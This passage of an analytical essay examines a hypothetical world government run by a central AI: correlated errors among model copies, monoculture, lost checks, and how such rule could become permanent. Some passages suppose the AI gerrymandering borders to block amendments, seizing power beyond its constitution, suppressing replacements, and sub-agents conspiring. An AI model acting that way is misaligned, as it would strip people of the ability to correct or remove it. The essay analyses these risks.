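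The court would also have no officers of its own. It would rely on the same sub-agents that took orders from the central AI, so a ruling against the central AI would have an effect only if they put the court's orders above the central AI's. The central AI could train them to do this, but it could later reverse that training. If it couldn't change their training, the court would have final authority over the limits of the central AI's power, and the central AI would no longer hold the highest authority alone.

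## Shared errors and the loss of independent comparison

A sub-agent can follow its instructions exactly and still be wrong. If all the sub-agents run on the same model, most of them may make the same mistake. These correlated errors limit how much a central AI can learn by asking its sub-agents or comparing their results.

### How much 100 opinions are worth

Suppose a new disease appears, and the central AI asks each of its 100 national sub-agents how many hospital beds the world will need per 100,000 people. Suppose also that a single estimate is typically wrong by 10 beds. If the errors are unrelated, the high estimates mostly cancel the low ones, and the average of all 100 is typically wrong by only 1 bed. But if the model the sub-agents share learned something false in training about how such diseases spread, that pushes all 100 estimates in the same direction, and averaging them doesn't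 remove the shared error.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation r between any two errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match. If a single error has variance s² (the average of its square), the average of n errors has variance

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The term containing n shrinks as more sub-agents join, but the first r stays. With 100 sub-agents and r = 0.5, the variance is 0.505s², so the average is still typically wrong by about 7 beds. Averaging two independent estimates would be about as accurate. In general, averaging the estimates of n judges is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r.

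| Correlation (r) | Worth of 10 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Worth of 10,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The value of r depends on the question. It could be low for questions about local facts, because a broken river gauge misleads only one city's sub-agent, and a sub-agent that drifts on its own makes errors the others don't share. It should be highest when a problem is new everywhere and every copy has to rely on what it learned in training.

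### How often current models make the same mistakes

Nobody has run thousands of copies of one model in different cities for years, so there is no direct measurement of r for such a government. But researchers have measured how often different models err together, and copies of one model should err together at least as often when they face the same question.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared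 with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which humans disagree, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected.

More accurate models may make the problem worse. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

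*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 350 older models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made matching mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. The correlation barely changed when they adjusted these results for question difficulty, which suggests that it isn't explained by good models failing only on the hardest questions.

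The same study suggests that replacing some copies with other companies' models would add less independence than one might expect. Adding weaker models increased independence more. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90%, but the three models from competing companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. A government could therefore make its panel more independent and still get worse answers.

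Asking the same model repeatedly also helps little. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that asking each medical question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and taking the majority answer did not make the models safe. In *PatchIsland* (2026), most of the AI agents that repaired security flaws stopped finding new repairs after about five runs. But two weaker agents repaired a few flaws that the two best agents missed.

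A majority vote can hide a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. If 15 cities each acted on a different model's advice, their results might eventually show which advice was right, but they would lose that comparison if they all followed the majority.

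*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models' forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The models' figure probably overstates their shared bias, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. Spiro also found signs that the models had inherited their biases from people. Officials in different human governments read the same textbooks and copy one another's policies, so their errors aren't independent either. Shared errors would count against a central AI only if its errors were more strongly correlated than those of human governments.

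### Whether models think of the same options

Most government decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer, and a shared model could do harm just by never suggesting a good policy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

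Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that answers to the same request resemble one another even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity, and Jiang and colleagues had not measured how alike human answers would be. But when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The remaining answers included many rarer ideas, and changing the request alone made the answers more varied. The paper leaves open whether the hivemind effect is real.

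Evidence about policy advice is thinner. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that models gave a narrow range of solutions to climate change, poverty and homelessness, and under-reported options such as reforming how landlords operate. In software, however, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) suggests that AI assistants have made programmers' style more uniform but left their overall approaches diverse. A central AI might therefore produce enough options if pressed for unusual ones, but city councils that accepted its first suggestion could all end up with the same policy.

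### One decision for 100 polities

Suppose 100 polities must decide whether to switch to a new variety of wheat, and whoever decides has a 1% chance of overlooking a fungus that destroys it. If each polity decides separately and their errors are unrelated, one harvest fails on average. If the central AI decides once for all of them, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no harvest fails and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

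If one polity's crop failed, the other 99 could replace the entire loss by each sending about 1% of their harvest. They could also check their fields for the fungus, and the affected polity could copy a neighbour that had kept the old variety. If all 100 crops failed, there would be no grain to send and no neighbour to copy. If the central AI made 100 unrelated decisions of this kind over the years, the chance that at least one failed everywhere would be about 63%.

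A single decision for all polities is safer when one polity's mistake can ruin all the others, as it could if a laboratory released a deadly virus. This is an argument for having the central AI decide on laboratory safety and leaving decisions about wheat to the polities.

But leaving decisions about wheat to the polities achieves little if they all take advice from copies of one model. In the federal version of the government, 100 ministers might each ask their national sub-agent about the new variety, get the same wrong answer and approve it in formally separate decisions, causing their harvests to fail together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied AI traders in simulated markets, predicts that this kind of shared risk remains however many agents join, though its experiments did not vary the number of agents.

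### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It is compared to monoculture in farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

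In their model, two firms take turns in random order to hire one candidate each. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm accurate enough that each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

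For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A human evaluator ranks them correctly with probability 0.60, and the algorithm does so with probability 0.63. Otherwise, each shuffles them at random.

| Choice | Average value of each firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both firms use their own evaluators | 6.60 |
| One firm switches to the algorithm | 6.72 for that firm, 6.56 for the other |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 6.58 |

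Each firm gains by switching, but once both have switched they are very slightly worse off than at the start. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, though a second, independent evaluator might have noticed her. The loss disappears if the algorithm's probability rises to 0.65. The result also depends on the firms competing for the same people. The model fits cities that compete for engineers, but not cities choosing a school timetable, because both can adopt the same one.

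Later findings are mixed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to be a serious risk there. Kim and colleagues simulated markets in which AI models read applications and every firm interviewed its top quarter. Even when 20 firms picked their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. But when firms had to keep making offers until they filled their posts, applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the most popular candidates could choose among many offers.

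Medical licensing is closer to the first simulation. If one city's sub-agent wrongly rejects a doctor's foreign degree, an independent official in the next city might accept it, but a copy of the same sub-agent probably won't.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less problematic than its critics suppose, and questions whether it makes this kind of exclusion more likely. The paper accepts that many different algorithms provide better information than one, if that one is no better than each of the others. A central AI might be much better. Suppose 100 human governments estimate the same number of hospital beds, each typically wrong by 10, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. Their average is typically wrong by about 4.6 beds. A single AI that is typically wrong by 3 would be more accurate than that average. The case against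 relying on one model is therefore weakest where the model is far more accurate than its alternatives and people can confirm this. On a new problem, they may be unable to confirm it.

### Five protections against a failing government

A bad singleton would lack five protections that, according to Bostrom, now limit the damage from a failing state: other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, knowledge may arrive from abroad, and better-run societies may serve as examples. Some of these protections could survive under a central AI if the failure begins in one polity and not at the centre, depending on which powers the AI reserves for itself.

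| Protection | Minimal version | Federal version | Unitary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries overtake the failing one | In wealth, but not in war | In wealth, but not in war | No, since no country sets its own policy |
| Others intervene | Other countries can use aid and trade, but only the central AI can use force | Only as far as the central AI allows | Only the central AI can |
| People leave | If another country admits them | If the rules on migration allow it | They can move, but not to another government |
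| Knowledge arrives from abroad | Yes, unless the central AI treats it as a weapons risk | Yes, with the same exception | Only if the central AI adopts it |
| A better example exists | On everything except security | On matters that stay within one country | Only if the central AI creates one |

The threat of conquest used to give rulers a reason to reform, because a government that let its economy decay might lose its territory to a stronger neighbour. Few people would want that threat back, but the peace that the central AI guarantees would also protect a bad government, which could stagnate for decades without having to pay for an army.

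In 1979, Tanzania's army drove out the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin after his troops had invaded Tanzania. No country could do this if a central AI controlled all force. The AI might remove such a ruler faster and with less bloodshed, but if it misjudged the situation or preferred to leave him in place, no one else could remove him.

Emigration helps the people who leave, and it can put pressure on the government they leave behind. In 1956, the economist Charles Tiebout argued that residents will move to the community whose taxes and services suit them best, assuming they can move freely, know what each community offers and have many to choose from. The minimal version could meet these conditions if countries opened their borders. In the unitary version, a family could choose among 10,000 cities, but the same ruler would govern all of them.

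Moving also doesn't help people escape errors in the shared model, even in the minimal version. A family might leave a city because the city's sub-agent overlooks a rare disease in children. The new city might have lower taxes and a better council, but its sub-agent would be a copy of the old one and would probably overlook the disease too.

Knowledge could spread faster than it does now. If engineers in one city found a cheap way to clean water, the central AI could share it with every other city the same day, without patents or national pride delaying it. But a false belief would spread just as fast, and cities that had replaced their own methods would have nothing to check it against.

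Seeing better examples elsewhere is the protection that depends most directly on differences between polities. During the Cold War, East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, who shared their language and much of their history, so poor results in the East were hard to blame on culture. Under the minimal and federal versions, people could still compare polities' tax systems or schools in this way, but not their security policies.

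### Scott's conditions for large-scale failure

Even without rivals abroad, people can sometimes stop a bad plan from within. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott studied ambitious government schemes that went badly wrong, such as Soviet collective farming and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages. He argued that the worst disasters needed four conditions:

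1. The state simplifies nature or society so that it can record and manage it.
2. Planners have too much confidence in science and in their own designs.
3. The state is willing and able to impose the plan by force.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

Scott introduced the first condition with the example of German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often spruce, to make the timber easy to measure. The first generation grew well, but the next grew much less because the foresters had removed plants and animals that kept the soil healthy. A forest of one species was also more vulnerable to storms and pests.

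A central AI could avoid some of this simplification. Foresters planted rows partly because they couldn't keep track of a million different trees, which an AI could do. But an AI would also have less reason to leave anything unrecorded, and it might still plant rows if it didn't measure the soil.

The central AI's confidence would depend partly on how it treated agreement among its sub-agents. If 100 copies approved a plan and the central AI counted them as 100 independent experts, it would be far too confident. It could correct for this with the formula for r, but it would first need to test its copies on questions whose answers it knew from another source.

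In all three versions, the central AI meets the ability part of the third condition, since nobody can defeat it. In the minimal version it uses force only for security, so a forestry plan in one country would need the support of that country's government. The versions differ more clearly on the fourth condition. Parliaments, newspapers and courts would remain in the minimal and federal versions, and they could stop a bad local plan before it spread. They could protest a plan that fell under the reserved powers, but they couldn't stop it. In the unitary version they couldn't stop any plan, so whether all four conditions were present would depend on the central AI's restraint and modesty.

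### Whether the centre could run its own experiments

A good central AI could deliberately create variety as well as preserve it. Bostrom suggests evolutionary algorithms, which create many variants and keep the ones that work best. The central AI could also choose 50 cities at random, give them a new school programme and compare them with 50 others. Comparisons between separate countries are rarely this clean, because the countries differ in many ways besides the policy. If such experiments worked, a central AI might learn faster than a world of rivals.

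China has tried something similar on a large scale. Its central government asks some localities to test a policy before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Policy Experimentation in China* draws on 19,812 government documents and identifies 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020.

Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, found three problems with China's policy experiments. Most took place in localities that were more favourable than average. In the 2021 working paper of the same title, over 80% of experiments favoured economically more developed places. Local politicians also put in extra effort during the trial that they could not repeat when the policy went national, and the central government did not fully allow for these distortions when it interpreted the results. Wang and Yang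 concluded that, although China's institutions make experiments possible on an unmatched scale, what the government learned may be biased and national policies may be distorted.

These problems add up. Suppose a school programme raises test scores by 8 points in rich cities and lowers them by 2 in poor ones. If half of all cities are rich, it raises scores by 3 points on average. A trial in nine rich cities and one poor one shows a gain of 7 points, or 9 if ambitious officials add another 2 through extra effort. A government that trusts this result expects three times the benefit it will get, and it may not notice that the programme harms poor cities.

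A central AI could avoid the first bias by choosing cities at random. Nothing would stop it in the unitary version. In the other two versions, schools belong to the polities, which could refuse to take part. The polities that agreed might be richer or better run than the rest, so respecting their right to refuse would bring back some of the bias that random choice removes.

Extra effort would be less of a problem if sub-agents had no careers to advance. But the teachers in trial cities would still be human and might work harder because they knew someone was watching. The central AI could also distort a trial by giving the trial cities more computing power or closer attention than it could give every city. It could reduce this effect by running the trial with the resources an ordinary city would get and continuing it for years.

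An AI should be best at interpreting the results carefully, since it could use standard statistical methods to correct for wealth and effort. But the same model would choose the policies to test, run the trials and judge the outcomes. If it did not propose reforming how landlords operate, no city would test the idea. If it did not predict that a programme would make children anxious, it might not measure anxiety, and the trial would look like a success in all 50 cities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* found a possible parallel in programming competitions. When organisers replaced the public test with a hidden one, scores fell further in competitions where the entries were more alike. Human rivals with different theories would be more likely to propose the missing policy or measure the missing outcome.

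Experiments also have a downside, and an overconfident central AI would see little reason to accept it. Suppose 100 cities use policy A and nobody has tried policy B. The better policy is worth 10 units more per city each year. The central AI could try B in ten cities for a year, and all 100 would switch if B turned out to be better. If all nine of Kohli's judges prefer A, the AI should be about 91% sure that A is better, but it would be 99.99% sure if it wrongly treated their votes as independent.

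| Belief that A is better | Expected cost of the trial | Expected gain in each later year | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 82 units | 90 units | Less than a year |
| 99.99% | About 100 units | 0.1 units | About 1,000 years |

The trial is well worth running at 91% but looks like a waste at 99.99%. A well-meaning central AI could therefore abolish useful differences between cities because it gave too much weight to its copies' agreement. Separate governments don't need to share one estimate, so a city that believes in B can try it even when the other 99 think it foolish, and the others can learn from the result without running the trial themselves.

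The central AI could keep some experiments running even when it is confident it knows the best policy, by letting every city reject its advice on local matters or by keeping a fixed share of cities on other policies. It could also monitor how similar its sub-agents' outputs are as an early warning, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes. None of these measures would let it test its most important reserved powers. To find out whether the world is safer without central control of weapons, it would have to exempt some countries from that control, and if the experiment went badly, the countries in the comparison group could be destroyed too.

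## How such a government could become permanent

The harm a mistaken central AI could do would depend partly on how long it stayed in power. Most human governments have fallen or changed almost completely within a few centuries. A government run by AI might last far longer because it would lack many of the weaknesses that brought down earlier ones.

### What lock-in means

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman studied this possibility for Forethought. They call a feature of the long-term future locked in when it goes from notably uncertain to much more predictable, with far fewer outcomes having more than a trivial chance. Suppose nobody can say today whether the world will still have private armies in 10,000 years. If a central AI took power with a permanent instruction to prevent them and the means to do so, there would almost certainly be none.

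Under Forethought's definition, something can be locked in even if it could still change. The philosopher Toby Ord had described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids this wording because it is hard to say what is possible for an AI whose makers designed it to reject certain changes. Such an AI might be free to lift the ban on private armies yet never do so. Forethought admits that its own definition also has a drawback, because it treats a rash decision the same way as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

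Forethought's case has three parts, which all assume that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve a detailed statement of goals for a very long time without losing any of it.
2. An institution made of AI systems could pursue those goals competently and faithfully until an outside force stopped it, or until the goals themselves required it to stop.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years.

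Forethought considers the first and third parts solid. It is less sure of the second because it can't rule out every way an AI's goals might drift. It is also more confident about millions of years than about trillions, which would require leaving the Earth and might involve meeting other civilisations.

### What ended earlier regimes

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by doing better than it does. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Forethought cites, members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to defeat it or show its people a better life, unless a group settled in space beyond its reach or another civilisation arrived.

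Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because so many lose power in other ways. A central AI wouldn't age, but a newer model that replaced it might also want something different. It could avoid this by never upgrading, but it would then have to stop everyone else from building a better AI.

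New technology changes who holds power and which ideas spread. Farming gathered people into larger groups and favoured hierarchies, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. A central AI could try to suppress a technology that threatened it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853, but a world government would face no foreign power that could prompt such a reversal. Forethought doubts that any invention could let a powerless group defeat an already dominant ruler. Its main uncertainty is computer security, because an attack might do more damage in a centralised world. The 10,101 agents of the example would be especially exposed because, as copies, they would all share any flaw.

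Rebellions succeed when soldiers and police join them or refuse to stop them, or when the rebels are strong enough to defeat the forces that stay loyal. AI could remove the risk of soldiers and police disobeying by replacing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones. Disloyalty would become a risk again if sub-agents conspired, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. If the central AI controlled far more machines than there were people, rebels could no longer defeat its loyal forces.

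Such a government might assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. That is about $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion a year for 8 billion people, several times the world's output. But Forethought cites estimates that the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $400 a year per person after 30 years.

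Forethought thinks much less surveillance would probably be enough. A dominant institution would mainly have to control powerful weapons and unauthorised departures into space, and possibly the spread of a few ideas or technologies. These are close to the reserved powers in the minimal version of the AI government, so even that version could become permanent.

### A constitution that an AI enforces

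A written constitution can't enforce itself or answer questions. Its authors die, and later officials decide what their words mean for inventions they never imagined. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to avoid this problem:

1. **Align.** Developers train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
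2. **Empower.** The AGI either runs the country itself or gets the final word in disputes. All military and police AIs obey the constitution and stop anyone from building AIs that don't.
3. **Store.** The government keeps copies of the AGI's parameters in several places.
4. **Reload.** From time to time, it starts up the original AGI to check whether the working AIs still have their original goals.

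MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who helped write the American constitution, to interpret it, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Suppose the government's constitution protects private letters, but 300 years later people send thoughts directly between brains, and a city's sub-agent has come to treat these messages as public. The government could start up the original AGI, explain the technology and ask whether the protection applies. The answer would depend on what the AGI was told, as it would with the fresh copies that a sub-agent might consult.

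MacAskill suggests that even without a dominant power, two countries could bind themselves by the same method if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey their treaty. Such an agreement could end a costly arms race. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an AI might keep enforcing an agreement after both parties had come to regret it.

### Digital error correction

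The third step has to protect the file from damage. Computer memory stores information as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a fault can flip one to the other. If a government keeps three copies and compares them regularly, it can restore a damaged bit to the value that the other two share. This fails only when the same bit flips in at least two copies between checks. If p is the chance that a bit flips in any one copy, and faults occur independently, the chance of failure is

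3p² − 2p³

Suppose the government keeps several copies of a constitution that takes up a million bits, about as much as a short book. Each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, and the government compares the copies once a year.

| Copies | Average number of wrong bits after the yearly check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 per century |
| 7 | 1 per 29,000 years |
| 9 | 1 per 8 million years |

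Real hardware is far more reliable than this, and error-correcting codes need less storage than full copies. Large files are almost as easy to protect. A model ten million times the size of this constitution would need only 15 copies for similar protection. Computers can also repeat each step of a calculation on several machines and use the most common answer, which prevents errors from building up while an AI is thinking.

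The method depends on faults being independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one data centre, so the government would store copies on different continents and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act could then destroy them all. But error correction also preserves any mistakes in the original, and it doesn't stop a working AI from changing as it learns.

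### How low the yearly risk would have to be

Perfect copies wouldn't make the government permanent if something could still overthrow it. If the chance of overthrow is p every year, the chance of lasting n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the government has a 1% risk of ending each year, its half-life is about 69 years, meaning it has an even chance of lasting that long. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 7 in 10 million, more than 14,000 times lower.

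Historical regimes were far from permanent. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600 and found that their lifetimes fitted a constant yearly risk of collapse, averaging about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same pattern with a typical lifetime of 300 years. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, calculated that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate over more than two millennia, with a half-life of 10 years.

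| Assumption | Yearly risk | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese emperor's reign | 6.7% | 10 years | Practically 0 |
| Illustrative government | 1% | 69 years | 0.004% |
| Arbesman's empires | 0.45% | 152 years | 1% |
| Ciliberti's empires | 0.33% | 208 years | 4% |
| Very stable government | 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |
| Even chance of a million years | 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.9% |

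The risk may not be constant. Researchers who studied a larger set of premodern states found that it rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate, the website Resilience reports. National constitutions, by contrast, seem most fragile when young; the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg told the Illinois News Bureau that they suffer "a lot of infant mortality".

A government could last much longer than its initial risk of ending would imply if that risk kept falling. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Seventeen of these doubling periods cover about 1.3 million years. A government with a 96% chance of surviving each period has an even chance of surviving them all, while one with a 90% chance has only about one chance in six. The government could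 start without a million-year plan, but even at 96% its yearly risk would have to halve with each period, falling to about 6 in 100 million by the last.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the government could face a risk of destruction of at most about 7 in 10 million per year. Natural disasters could easily exceed that limit. Forethought cites Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century, which is about 1 in a million per year. Forethought replies that an AI government would be harder to destroy than humanity. Dust from a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption kills people by blocking sunlight and ruining crops, but computers could run on nuclear power, so the government might survive even if the people it governed did not.

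Nobody could confirm by waiting that such a government's yearly risk of collapse was low enough for it to last a million years. With a yearly risk of 0.01%, it would have a 90% chance of surviving its first thousand years, so surviving that long would be little evidence that the risk was any lower.

### Entrenched errors and protected rights

A permanent government could make a moral mistake permanent. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, points out that locking in the values of slavery would seem terrible today, and that future generations may see some of today's values the same way. MacAskill argued in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone noticed them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that designers have to choose values at one moment in history,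 and that these choices can outlast the moral understanding behind them.

False beliefs could last in a similar way. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. The paper models mathematically how a group could become convinced of something false, and reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new GPT models were released. These drops fit the hypothesis, but other changes at the same time could have contributed. Under a central AI, the loop could also include schools and official statistics. If the AI wrongly believed that a food additive was safe, it would teach this to children, some of whom would later repeat it in health reports, and the next model would learn from those reports that the additive was safe.

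But stability can also protect things worth keeping. A ban on a weapon that could destroy civilisation may fail completely if it lapses after 500 years, because allowing the weapon even once is dangerous. People might also want to ban slavery permanently. Forethought adds that a world open to every change could fall to a dictator, so some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in later.

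Some proposals would therefore lock in only the conditions for changing everything else. Forethought suggests an institution that resists all changes except those made through approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. Formation Research gives the example of a permanent rule against banning criticism. Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that a central power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition might itself become the source of the lock-in. This is a serious problem for a central AI, because it would need the power to overrule any polity to enforce the rule against banning criticism, and it could use that same power to ban criticism.

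### Who controls amendment

An amendment rule is meant to let people correct mistakes in the constitution while keeping the rights and the weapons ban. Suppose a two-thirds majority of the 100 national polities can pass an amendment. Somebody still has to count the votes, decide whether the amendment applies to a particular case and carry it out. If the central AI does all of this, the polities can change the constitution only as long as the AI accepts the result.

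The AI could even follow the two-thirds rule and still defeat an amendment. Suppose 70 of 100 polities favour an amendment, which needs 67 votes to pass. If the central AI can redraw borders, it could split ten of the 30 opposing polities in two. The amendment would then need 74 of 110 votes, and 70 would no longer be enough. The AI could defend each new border on ordinary administrative grounds.

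Voters' opinions may also be less independent than they look. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then allow free elections, because the population would have been designed to approve of him. If a central AI designed or educated the electorate, a unanimous vote to keep it would be poor evidence that it deserved to stay.

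Giving someone other than the AI the final say over its constitution changes who rules. If the governing board of the project that built the AI can amend the constitution in practice, the board holds the highest authority and the AI works for it. If nobody can amend it, the people who wrote it continue to rule after they die. A court that supervised amendments would have the same trouble staying independent and enforcing its rulings as a court that settled disputes between cities and the centre.

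The founders also have to decide whether the amendment rule can be used to change itself. If it can, two-thirds of the polities could vote in a single bad year to require unanimity from then on, and one polity could block every later reform. If it can't, the founders have made the rule itself permanent. Either way, permanence depends most on who operates the amendment process and whether anyone else can make them obey it.

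### Whether a permanent government would stay the same

The central AI's goals might drift as it learns, just as a sub-agent's might. Hanson argues that an immortal mind need not have stable values, since firms, cities and nations can also live indefinitely and their values often change. Forethought replies that a sufficiently cautious institution could prevent drift by halting philosophy and even technology altogether. This might work, but the institution would give up much of the good government that could justify a central AI. For example, it might refuse to study new diseases because the research could change its values.

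Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* raises another doubt, which is that such a government might decay as large software systems do. These systems become harder to change as programmers add features, because parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Reorganising the code can help for a while, but users almost always replace the system in the end. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, and the Roman emperor Justinian had his simplified. Reloading the original AGI would undo changes to the AI, but not to the centuries of laws, records and programs around it. Even so, the government might get steadily worse without falling. People replace old software when someone has written something better, and a central AI could prevent anyone from preparing a replacement.

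A more hopeful objection is that careful reflection may lead everyone to similar values. If so, a central AI that started with cruel laws might reason its way to better ones, and it would matter less whose values it started with. Forethought concedes that its claim would then be false for any institution that pursued philosophy ambitiously, though it would still hold for those that refused to. Even incoherent values could last if a government prevented people from examining them, so convergence protects the world only if the central AI keeps examining its values and acts on its conclusions.

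The history of constitutions also gives reason to doubt that a document can bind the future. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half last more than 19 years. Their 2007 paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identified ambitious executives as a principal threat and found that wars and other crises also destabilise constitutions. MacAskill might answer that some of the American founders' liberal values have persisted for over 250 years. He thinks they could last far longer if the United States built superintelligence first and used it to enforce them.

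If an AI enforced the constitution, there would be no ambitious human executive and, in a united world, no foreign wars. But the AI would be both executive and guardian of the constitution. If it tried to take more power than the constitution allowed, there would be no separate army or police force to stop it. The AI might then rule permanently, even after the constitution had failed.

### From feasible to likely

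Forethought argues mainly that people could build a permanent government, not that they will. It concedes that perhaps almost no one would choose to create an institution they could never change. Rival countries would also have to agree on what to preserve, which Forethought considers a bigger obstacle than the cost.

There are some reasons to expect lock-in. If a society has a fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the total chance passes one half after about 700 years, though people who saw the danger could reduce the yearly chance. Stability can also grow in small steps that each seem sensible. A government might first secure itself against attack for a few decades, then improve the tests for its AI systems, without ever holding a vote on whether to rule forever.

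MacAskill goes further and thinks persistent effects are reasonably likely within our lifetimes. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and a fall of one third would typically bring them about 18% closer to the average. The figure is his personal judgement, not a model's result, and it covers many events besides a central AI, including human dictatorship and the settlement of space. Hanson doubts one of the main routes to such an outcome, in which a single AI project suddenly leaves everyone else behind.

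### Sunset clauses and periodic renewal

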